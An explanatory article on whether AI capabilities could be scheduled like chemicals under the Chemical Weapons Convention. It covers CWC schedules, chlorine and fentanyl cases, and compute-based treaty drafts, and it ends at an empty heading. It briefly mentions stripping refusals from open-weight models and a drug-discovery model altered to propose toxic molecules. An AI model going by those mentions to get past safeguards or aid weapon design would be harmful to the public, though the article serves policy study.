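# Why widespread legitimate use makes it hard to rank AI capabilities the way the Chemical Weapons Convention ranks chemicals

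## What would it mean to put AI capabilities on a treaty schedule?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. An agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check that members comply. Many substances that could go into a weapon also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. The rules for making, trading and reporting a chemical depend on which list it is on.

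Researchers and officials who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often look for parts they could reuse in older arms control treaties, commonly the CWC. To reuse the CWC's ranking system, governments would list things that AI models can do, sort them by danger, and put stricter rules on the more dangerous ones. As of December 2026, no treaty contains such a list.

### Schedules and tiers

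A schedule is a list annexed to a treaty that names items and attaches duties to them. The main text holds the general obligations, such as the duty never to make chemical weapons, and it seldom changes because an amendment usually requires new negotiation and ratification. Names, quantities and thresholds go in the annex, which members can revise more easily. CWC members, for example, can change the Annex on Chemicals by a shorter procedure that needs no ratification. The United Nations drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 work in a similar way. The World Health Organization recommends where a new drug belongs, and a commission votes, without changing the treaty text.

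A tier is one level in a ranking of hazards, with its own set of duties. Schedule 1 of the CWC includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and members may keep only small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which plastics makers use in bulk, and mostly requires declarations, with some inspections. Schedule 2 lies between them.

People drafting AI treaties have already found that they need an annex. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents its numerical thresholds as best guesses and suggests that such details would probably sit outside a final treaty text. Its *Article II* leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to "an Annex", which would list hardware.

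An annex of AI capabilities would have to describe what a model can do, for example "can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them". Negotiators would then need a test to decide whether a given model fits the description, a tier to put it in, and duties for whoever builds or runs it, perhaps outside testing, reporting, or a ban on publishing the model. Chemicals are easier to list because a substance such as sarin has a structural formula, and a competent laboratory can establish whether a sample contains it.

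### Capabilities, models and safeguards

A capability is something an AI model can do, whatever people use it for. A security team and a criminal gang may use the same capability on the same program, one to repair it and the other to break into it. A general-purpose capability is useful for a very wide range of tasks, most of them harmless.

Developers train an AI model as a single large network on text, code and other data, and its many capabilities come out of that training together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, notes that under current methods engineers do not write a model's behaviour by hand and cannot debug it line by line. The same model can draft a contract and explain how a virus enters a cell, and it has no separate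 biology component for an inspector to find and seal.

Three capabilities will serve as examples throughout:

- **Code generation** is the writing and repair of software. According to *Radical Optionality*, engineers at some frontier labs report that current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. The same skill helps attackers: in November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry.
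- **Biology knowledge** lets a model explain mechanisms, plan experiments and interpret results. It is useful to a vaccine laboratory, and parts of it would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.
- **Autonomy** is how far a system carries out long or consequential tasks without human direction. Customers pay for it because it saves them work, and it also means that an error or an attack can run for longer before a person notices.

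How much control anyone keeps over these capabilities depends on how the developer releases the model. Many frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time) are hosted, which means the developer keeps the weights, the numbers set during training, on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, and anyone can then copy, run and modify the model. A treaty duty to withdraw a dangerous model could therefore be carried out for a hosted model, but it would achieve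 very little for an open-weight one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Developers use safeguards to stop or limit harmful use of their models. They filter questions and answers, monitor accounts, check who is asking before granting access, and train models to refuse certain requests. These measures limit what a user can get out of a model, but the underlying capability may remain. People who download an open-weight model can often train the refusals away, and they have no reason to run the developer's filters. Safeguards on hosted models are imperfect too. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.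 Anyone writing a schedule would have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off, and that choice could move the same model from one tier to another.

### Who has proposed the Convention as a model

Several groups have proposed borrowing from the CWC, mostly for its methods of checking compliance. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five international security arrangements, including the CWC and its agency, the OPCW. They concluded that strong inspection powers had been vital to the OPCW and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the lack of verification had undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. They also suggested that an AI agreement might attract members by sharing safe applications, much as the OPCW supports its members' peaceful chemistry.

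*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest use of the chemical precedent, in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button". Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. CWC members declare relevant facilities and materials each year, and under the plan governments would declare data centres and register advanced chips. The plan treats chips as the equivalent of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, which the Convention controls. It also copies the challenge inspection, a surprise visit that one member can request when it suspects another of cheating.

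Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention the schedules as a way of classifying substances by their potential for misuse, but they don't draw up a matching list of AI capabilities. In their view, tests of dangerous capabilities miss failure modes that nobody has thought of, whereas the number of calculations in a training run is objective and known early. They concede that any fixed compute threshold will go out of date, because better algorithms will let developers reach the same ability with less compute. They therefore propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests. The threshold would serve much the same purpose as a treaty annex that lists substances.

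MIRI's draft treaty makes a similar choice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) credits the CWC as the model for its challenge inspections and dispute settlement, and as one of the models for its amendment procedure and review conferences. The draft does have tiers, but it defines them by the number of arithmetic operations in training:

| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Monitoring, with prior approval from inspectors |
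| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are severe. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the threshold for the general ban. A technical body could update the thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes that would last up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. Exceptions allow some legitimate use. The technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and the restrictions on research leave room for applications such as medical diagnosis.

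The OPCW's record gives these plans mixed support. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that members have destroyed virtually all declared stockpiles under verification, but also that enforcement remains difficult against powerful or uncooperative states. Both plans borrow the challenge inspection, which the Convention authorises but the OPCW has never carried out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

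Inspecting computers also raises problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, but places the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, at the research stage. A post from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, predicts that an AI treaty will need a new inspection model, probably a hybrid of existing ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, Aaron Scher cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions as evidence that states have done comparable things before, but warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be a normal undertaking.

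The CWC also binds states, which then pass laws that bind their companies. An AI treaty would need the same second step because private firms build most frontier models. The OPCW currently has no authority over these firms. It published a report on AI and the Convention in March 2026 and wants AI companies to engage with it, but it cannot compel them to hand over test results, as Tech Policy Press explains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

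### Where treaty efforts stand in December 2026

The most prominent government initiative is British. In September 2026 Burnham said that the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November the plan became the Manchester Compact, with four "guardrails" that the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

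The announcement has no annex or list of capabilities. Its last guardrail combines the two aims that a schedule would have to reconcile, but gives no rule for reconciling them. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may add detail. Dedicated British legislation will wait for the international talks, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

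The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) argue for a wider agreement in a two-part essay for the online journal Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both rivals, the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* holds that states can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audit. This approach would regulate how developers build and release models rather than rank what the models can do.

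There is no consensus that a treaty is within reach. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

Separate United Nations talks in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons. Before a November conference there, a Peruvian diplomat proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, "AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes"). According to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026), the governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be binding. Because those talks concern a class of weapons, they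 would not settle how to treat a general-purpose model that writes software for hospitals and can also write malware.

### The sorting problem

Any treaty on dual-use technology has to deal with legitimate users, which is harder for some technologies than others. Mark Daley's War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The plant that houses it may also hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley argues that this mixing of uses is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection regime.

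The CWC accounts for legitimate use partly by making commercial use one of its criteria for ranking chemicals. A chemical that industry needs in large quantities generally falls in a tier with lighter controls. This works when the deadliest agents have few commercial uses. Code generation, biology knowledge and autonomy are among the most concerning AI capabilities, but people use them almost everywhere, so the same criterion would push all three towards the tier with the lightest controls.

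## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention rank chemicals?

Commercial use is one of several criteria that CWC members consider when they rank a chemical. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the criteria in about a page of guidelines, followed by the schedules. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, and the three schedules together contain 47 numbered entries. Some entries name a single substance, while others describe a family. The first entry in Schedule 1, for example, covers sarin, its relative soman and every other compound that has the same core and whose side groups fall within stated limits. The schedules therefore cover far more than 47 substances. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the CWC reports that members had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023.

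### The criteria

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used as one | No such criterion | Produced, stockpiled or used as one |
| Risk to the Convention's purpose | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "a risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would enable" use as a weapon | "could enable" it | "might enable" it |
| Role as a precursor | Used in the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Used in a final-stage reaction for, or important in making, a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part A | Important in making a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part B |
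| Permitted use | "little or no use" | Not produced in large commercial quantities | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

A chemical's record as a weapon does little to distinguish the schedules. It is one criterion for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, but not for Schedule 2.

The schedules differ more in how they describe risk. The wording weakens from "high risk" in Schedule 1 to "significant risk" in Schedule 2 and plain "risk" in Schedule 3, and the verbs weaken from "would" to "could" to "might". The annex doesn't define these words with lethal doses or other numbers, so members have to judge each case. It gives some guidance for Schedule 1, where a chemical counts as high risk if it meets at least one of three conditions: it is toxic enough, and has the other properties needed, to serve as a weapon; it can be used as a precursor in the last stage of production, even inside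 a munition; or it closely resembles a chemical already in Schedule 1 and has, or is likely to have, comparable properties. Under the last condition, members can list a substance before anyone has made a weapon from it.

From Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, the risk from the chemicals falls and their permitted use rises. The Convention calls permitted uses "purposes not prohibited", and they include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Use is judged for Schedule 1 by whether a chemical has any real permitted use, and for Schedules 2 and 3 by how much of it industry produces. Large-scale production is a Schedule 3 criterion because heavier controls on such chemicals would burden industry, not because it is dangerous in itself. The UK government's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and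 relevance to chemical warfare".

The ranking is rough because the Convention's guidelines state that the criteria "shall be taken into account", but don't specify how many a chemical must meet or how much weight each one carries.

### What each schedule triggers

The duties are in a separate part of the treaty, the Verification Annex, which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* prints in full.

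| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1 tonne | None | None |
| Sites declare | All production, except laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Production, processing or consumption above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Production above 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspection | All declared facilities, with monitoring instruments on site | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | Random selection among sites above 200 tonnes a year |
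| Exports | To members only, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | To members only | To non-members only with an end-use certificate |

The one-tonne ceiling applies to all of a country's Schedule 1 chemicals added together. It limits both what the country holds at any moment and what it acquires in a year. The chemicals may be used only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks. A country that makes them normally does so at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. It may also approve one other site that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and others that each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year are exempt from declaration and inspection, unless the work is protective.

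Schedule 2 has three declaration thresholds because its chemicals differ so much: 1 kg for BZ, an incapacitating drug, 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals, and 1 tonne for precursors. A site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next year. Routine inspections begin at ten times the declaration threshold. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours. They check that the site's figures are right, that nobody has diverted the chemical to a banned purpose, and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals outside the rules.

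Only producers of Schedule 3 chemicals must declare their sites, so a factory that buys such a chemical and uses it up does not have to. Inspectors give five days' notice, stay for at most 24 hours and see company records only if the host country agrees that this would help. A country's yearly inspections, including those of certain plants that make unlisted chemicals, cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year.

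Schedule 3 chemicals are produced in far larger quantities than nerve agents. The Schedule 3 declaration level is 30 tonnes, which is 300,000 times the 100 g below which a medical laboratory can make a nerve agent without declaring it. The form for Schedule 3 producers has a top band for output above 100,000 tonnes, and since a revision to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), governments have been able to report their national totals in kilotonnes.

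### Four chemicals worked through

Sarin fits every Schedule 1 criterion that can apply to a finished agent. States have produced and stockpiled it, and a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It is extremely toxic, closely related to other listed nerve agents, and has no industrial use.

**Thiodiglycol** is a solvent for inks and dyes, and a precursor of mustard gas, a blistering agent in Schedule 1. It isn't very poisonous itself, so the case for listing it rests on what people can make from it. It comes close to the Schedule 1 description of a last-stage precursor, but its use in inks counts against putting it there, because Schedule 1 chemicals should have little or no permitted use. Industry also doesn't make enough of it for Schedule 3, so it is in Schedule 2, part B. An ink maker that consumes 5 tonnes a year has to declare this, but routine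 inspections start only above 10 tonnes.

Phosgene is in Schedule 3 because industry uses it in bulk to make plastics. Its history and toxicity alone would suggest Schedule 1, since it kills by damaging the lungs and armies used it in the First World War. A plant that produces 150 tonnes a year must be declared but faces no routine inspection, while one that produces 5,000 tonnes can be randomly selected for inspection.

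**Triethanolamine** is an ingredient of cosmetics, detergents and cement additives. It is also a precursor of HN3, one of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1. It resembles thiodiglycol in most ways that matter to the guidelines, since neither is very poisonous and each can be made into a blistering agent in Schedule 1. But industry makes far more triethanolamine, so it is in Schedule 3. A cosmetics firm can buy hundreds of tonnes of it without making a site declaration.

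Negotiators also exempted some products by name. For example, one Schedule 2 entry covers a broad family of phosphorus compounds but excludes fonofos, an insecticide.

### Nitrogen mustard and the limits of the criteria

Another nitrogen mustard, HN2, is in Schedule 1 even though doctors have treated lymphomas with it since the 1940s, under the name mechlorethamine. This is partly because "little or no use" leaves room for a drug that hospitals need in small amounts. It is also because members were instructed to take the criteria into account, so a legitimate use did not rule out listing HN2, and they could weigh its small medical benefit against its toxicity and its history as a weapons agent.

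The Schedule 1 rules allow a pharmaceutical company to make up to 10 kg of such a drug a year at an approved site, provided the country stays under its one-tonne limit.

When the rules got in the way of medical work with saxitoxin, members changed the notice requirement but kept the chemical in Schedule 1. Saxitoxin is a shellfish poison with medical and diagnostic uses that require only tiny amounts. Since 1999, a sender has been able to ship up to 5 milligrams for those purposes without the usual 30 days' notice, as long as the OPCW is notified by the time of the transfer.

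### The 2019 amendment

Members did not change the schedules between 1997 and 2020. Throughout that time the lists omitted the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon.

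In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia responded with a package of five groups, one of them carbamates, a chemically unrelated class of nerve agents. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal in January 2019. The Council rejected the Russian one in February, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.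 Britain's deputy representative "fully shares this assessment", according to the *Statement by Nicola Stewart* (2019). Russia later dropped the disputed group, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019.

The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect. They consist of four entries: the two Novichok families, one further Novichok, and the carbamates.

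It is harder to establish which criteria the new entries met. Members adopted them in two decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Both state that the chemicals meet the Schedule 1 guidelines, but neither goes through the criteria one by one. The European Union (2019) likewise reported only the OPCW staff's overall finding that the two Novichok families qualified.

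The case for listing the Novichoks is easy to reconstruct. An attacker had used one as a weapon, they closely resemble one another, and the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them. Their toxicity is less certain than their reputation suggests, since Costanzi and Koblentz cite computer studies whose results conflict with the very high figures from a former Soviet chemist.

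The United States researched the carbamates during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons, and their structure is unlike that of the older nerve agents. They are probably in Schedule 1 because they are toxic and have no substantial peaceful use.

The new entries soon proved too narrow. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that shared features with several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Kelle treats the episode as part of a wider weakness of lists. The poisoning was still illegal, because the Convention's general purpose criterion bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including unlisted ones such as chlorine.

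### Three conditions that make the ranking workable

The ranking depends on three facts about chemicals: a molecule has a fixed identity, inspectors can measure its quantity, and the deadliest agents have little commercial use.

The fixed identity of chemicals mattered after the Salisbury attack, when several laboratories working independently for the OPCW confirmed that the chemical used had the molecular structure Britain had reported. They did not need to agree that it was a "Novichok", a word that does not appear in the schedules. Most known chemicals also have a registry number, but variants of the same molecule can have different numbers or none. A chemist can still recognise these variants from their structure. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) therefore passes on advice from the agency's scientists not to rely on the numbers alone, and to treat such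 variants as belonging to the same schedule.

The schedules' thresholds are based on quantity. A factory's operator knows how many tonnes it made, and an inspector can check that figure against the factory's records, stores and equipment. Tonnage is also a reasonable guide to military danger, since an army would need a lot of gas to use it on a battlefield. It is a poor guide to the danger of assassination, because the Amesbury perfume bottle held enough to kill but far too little to reach a threshold measured in kilograms.

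Limiting each country to one tonne of nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals costs businesses almost nothing, because the deadliest agents have so little commercial use. A similar limit on phosgene would shut down much of the plastics industry. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide already fit the ranking imperfectly, because they are former weapons but are in Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls. Negotiators could accept that for a few older and less potent poisons. If industry found a large-scale use for something as lethal as sarin, the risk criterion would point to Schedule 1 and the commercial criterion to Schedule 3, and the guidelines have no rule for deciding between them.

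## How does the Convention treat chemicals too useful to list?

The Convention's negotiators knew that industry depends on many poisons, and they dealt with this mainly outside the schedules. Article II bans toxic chemicals according to what people intend to do with them, whether or not they appear in a schedule. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI capabilities.

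### The general purpose criterion

The OPCW's published text of Article II defines three things as chemical weapons, "together or separately": certain chemicals, munitions designed to cause harm by releasing them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. The criterion is in the part on chemicals.

That part begins with the very broad phrase "Toxic chemicals and their precursors". A toxic chemical is anything that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition applies regardless of where the chemical comes from or how it is made, so it also covers substances that nobody has discovered yet. A precursor is an ingredient used at any stage of production. Without further conditions, the chlorine stored at a waterworks would count as a chemical weapon.

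The treaty therefore makes an exception for chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". It allows peaceful work, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, including riot control, and military activities that don't rely on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel. Any other purpose is illegal, so members don't have to amend the treaty when someone invents a new way to poison people. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, describes prohibition as the treaty's default condition.

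The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. Inspectors can check the types and quantities instead of relying only on a government's word. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs small amounts of nerve agent, so a store of fifty tonnes would contradict any claim that it was for this testing.

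Article II also uses quantity to identify weapons factories. A plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it was built or used, at any time since 1946, to make a Schedule 1 chemical or an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below 1 tonne are exempt. The rule can therefore cover a factory whose chemical is on no schedule if that chemical has almost no peaceful use, but not if it has a large market.

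Under the Annex on Chemicals, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A company that makes an unlisted poison does not have the duties attached to the schedules, but using that poison as a weapon still violates the treaty. An ink maker's stock of thiodiglycol is not a weapon just because Schedule 2 lists the chemical.

Tear gas can be legal or illegal depending on its use. Police may use it against rioters, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) reports that 137 members had declared stocks of riot control agents by the end of 2024. That year Ukraine asked the agency for help with an incident on the front line near the village of Illinka. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade shell and in soil from a trench. Chemical analysis alone could not show who had used the gas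 or why.

### Chlorine

Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use it to make plastics, medicines and many other products. Soon after a chlorine attack in Syria in 2018, The Trench put world chlorine production at more than 55 million tonnes a year.

Chlorine is also one of the oldest modern chemical weapons. German troops released it from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and it damages the lungs so badly that victims can drown in their own fluid. It has a record as a weapon, it is toxic, and industry makes it in bulk, so it would fit the criteria for Schedule 3 about as well as phosgene does, yet it is not on any schedule. According to The Trench, no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s thought anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and the volumes were too large for any inspection system to work.

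The negotiators were wrong about chlorine's future use. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW supervised the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents, but Syria could keep chlorine for ordinary purposes such as water treatment. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people.

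The investigators could reach that finding even though chlorine is not on the schedules. Chlorine can kill through its chemical action on the body, so it is a toxic chemical under Article II, and dropping it on people's homes is not one of the four permitted purposes. The investigators had to establish what substance harmed the victims, how it reached the building and who released it, using evidence such as samples, witness accounts and the condition of the cylinders. They did not have to show that Syria had made too much chlorine or failed to declare it.

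Evidence of this kind is often hard to get. In 2024 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported on three alleged attacks with toxic chemicals in Syria in 2017, and in each case it had too little information to decide whether an attack had taken place. The separate team that identifies perpetrators was still refused access to the relevant places and to Syrian officials throughout 2024.

Putting chlorine on a schedule might not have helped much, because Syria also hid weapons it was required to declare. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, states that the agency could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy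 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the old government's undeclared arsenal.

### Plants declared by what they can make

The general purpose criterion does not show inspectors where to look, so the Convention also has rules for "other chemical production facilities", plants that make unscheduled chemicals but might be able to make weapons.

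The rules apply to discrete organic chemicals, a class that includes nearly all compounds of carbon. A site must declare itself if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled chemicals in this class in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Those elements matter because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already handles such compounds may be easier to convert to making weapons. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

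A pesticide factory may therefore have to declare itself even if none of its products is on a schedule. It reports its location, its main activities and a broad range for its output, but it doesn't have to name every chemical. Inspectors visit some of these sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Chlorine contains no carbon, so these rules don't cover a plant that makes only chlorine either.

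The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how many sites the regime covers and how few its inspectors see:

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The other facilities make up 84 per cent of all declared sites. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit each one once. The agency carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024. It took and analysed samples in only six of those 200.

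The 2024 inspections found no sign of a weapons programme, but inspectors asked for more information in declarations after 108 visits, and 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. Three visits went to sites that were not subject to inspection, because their declarations had been filled in incorrectly. The regime gives the OPCW a good record of where capable plants are, and the chance of an inspection may deter some cheating. But a 3 per cent inspection rate is not a reliable way to catch a plant that has secretly changed its production.

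### The 2021 decision on fentanyl and similar drugs

Members faced a harder version of the problem with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics, sedatives and opioids like fentanyl. Hospitals need these drugs, but a government could also spray them to knock people out, and Article II permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. Russian forces used an incapacitating gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002. This left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY.

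None of the schedules suited fentanyl. It has far more medical use than the Schedule 1 criteria allow for, and listing it in Schedule 2 or 3 would have created paperwork for drug companies without stopping the police from using it.

In December 2021 members instead voted, by 85 to 10, to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that spraying these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision rules out this one use for the whole class, without naming any drug, and does not affect other permitted uses such as surgery.

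The decision is based on advice from the OPCW's scientists. The OPCW (2021) explained that fentanyl is considered safe under controlled medical conditions but can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and the police need it to work fast. Nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a crowded theatre, as an anaesthetist can for a single patient.

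Russia opposed the plan. Its paper on an earlier draft, *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), objected that the draft neither listed the chemicals nor defined the class. Russia argued that almost any chemical that affects the body also involves the central nervous system, so each government would interpret the ban in its own way and could easily accuse others of breaking it. Russia also warned that the ban could harm medicine, since drug companies are developing inhaled painkillers and migraine treatments. After the vote, Russia's envoy told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields.

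The worry about medicine looks weak, because the decision covers only law enforcement and not, for example, a patient's use of an inhaler. The objection about definitions is stronger. The decision describes the chemicals by their effects, which are mainly on the central nervous system and usually go beyond brief irritation of the senses. That description separates fentanyl from tear gas, but it would not settle every borderline case. A list would be clearer, but a government could then switch to a close relative of a listed drug. Members chose broad coverage and accepted that there would be some disputes about its limits.

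### AI and chemicals that no schedule names

AI could make unlisted chemicals a bigger problem. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts warns that the known chemical warfare agents have thousands of possible relatives, which may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools can help people search through these molecules much faster.

The experts cite an experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. The researchers did not make the chemicals.

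AI can also help plan how to make a molecule. Retrosynthesis tools work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients, and might find a route to a nerve agent that uses only unscheduled precursors. The working group calls such gaps "blind spots" in the verification regime and recommends that the OPCW use the same tools to find them first.

Making a chemical weapon has traditionally required practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment. The working group found that AI planning tools can reduce the expertise and time needed to find a synthesis route. Cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments, could also remove some of the hands-on work. One study the group cites counted 15 organisations offering such services. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would then give inspectors incomplete information.

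The general purpose criterion already bans any of these new molecules as a weapon. But the OPCW might not learn of one beforehand, because nobody has to declare an unlisted chemical made in small amounts. AI may therefore weaken the system for spotting violations early without narrowing the ban itself.

The working group suggests looking for warning signs online, such as repeated high-risk requests to a chemical design tool, attempts to hide the user's identity, requests about highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose", and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason. The last two require judging the user's purpose, which is hard because a toxicologist and a poisoner might type the same request. The group also discusses having vendors check who their users are and what they want before giving them access to advanced tools. The OPCW can only encourage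 such checks, since it has no authority over the vendors.

### Applying a purpose rule to AI

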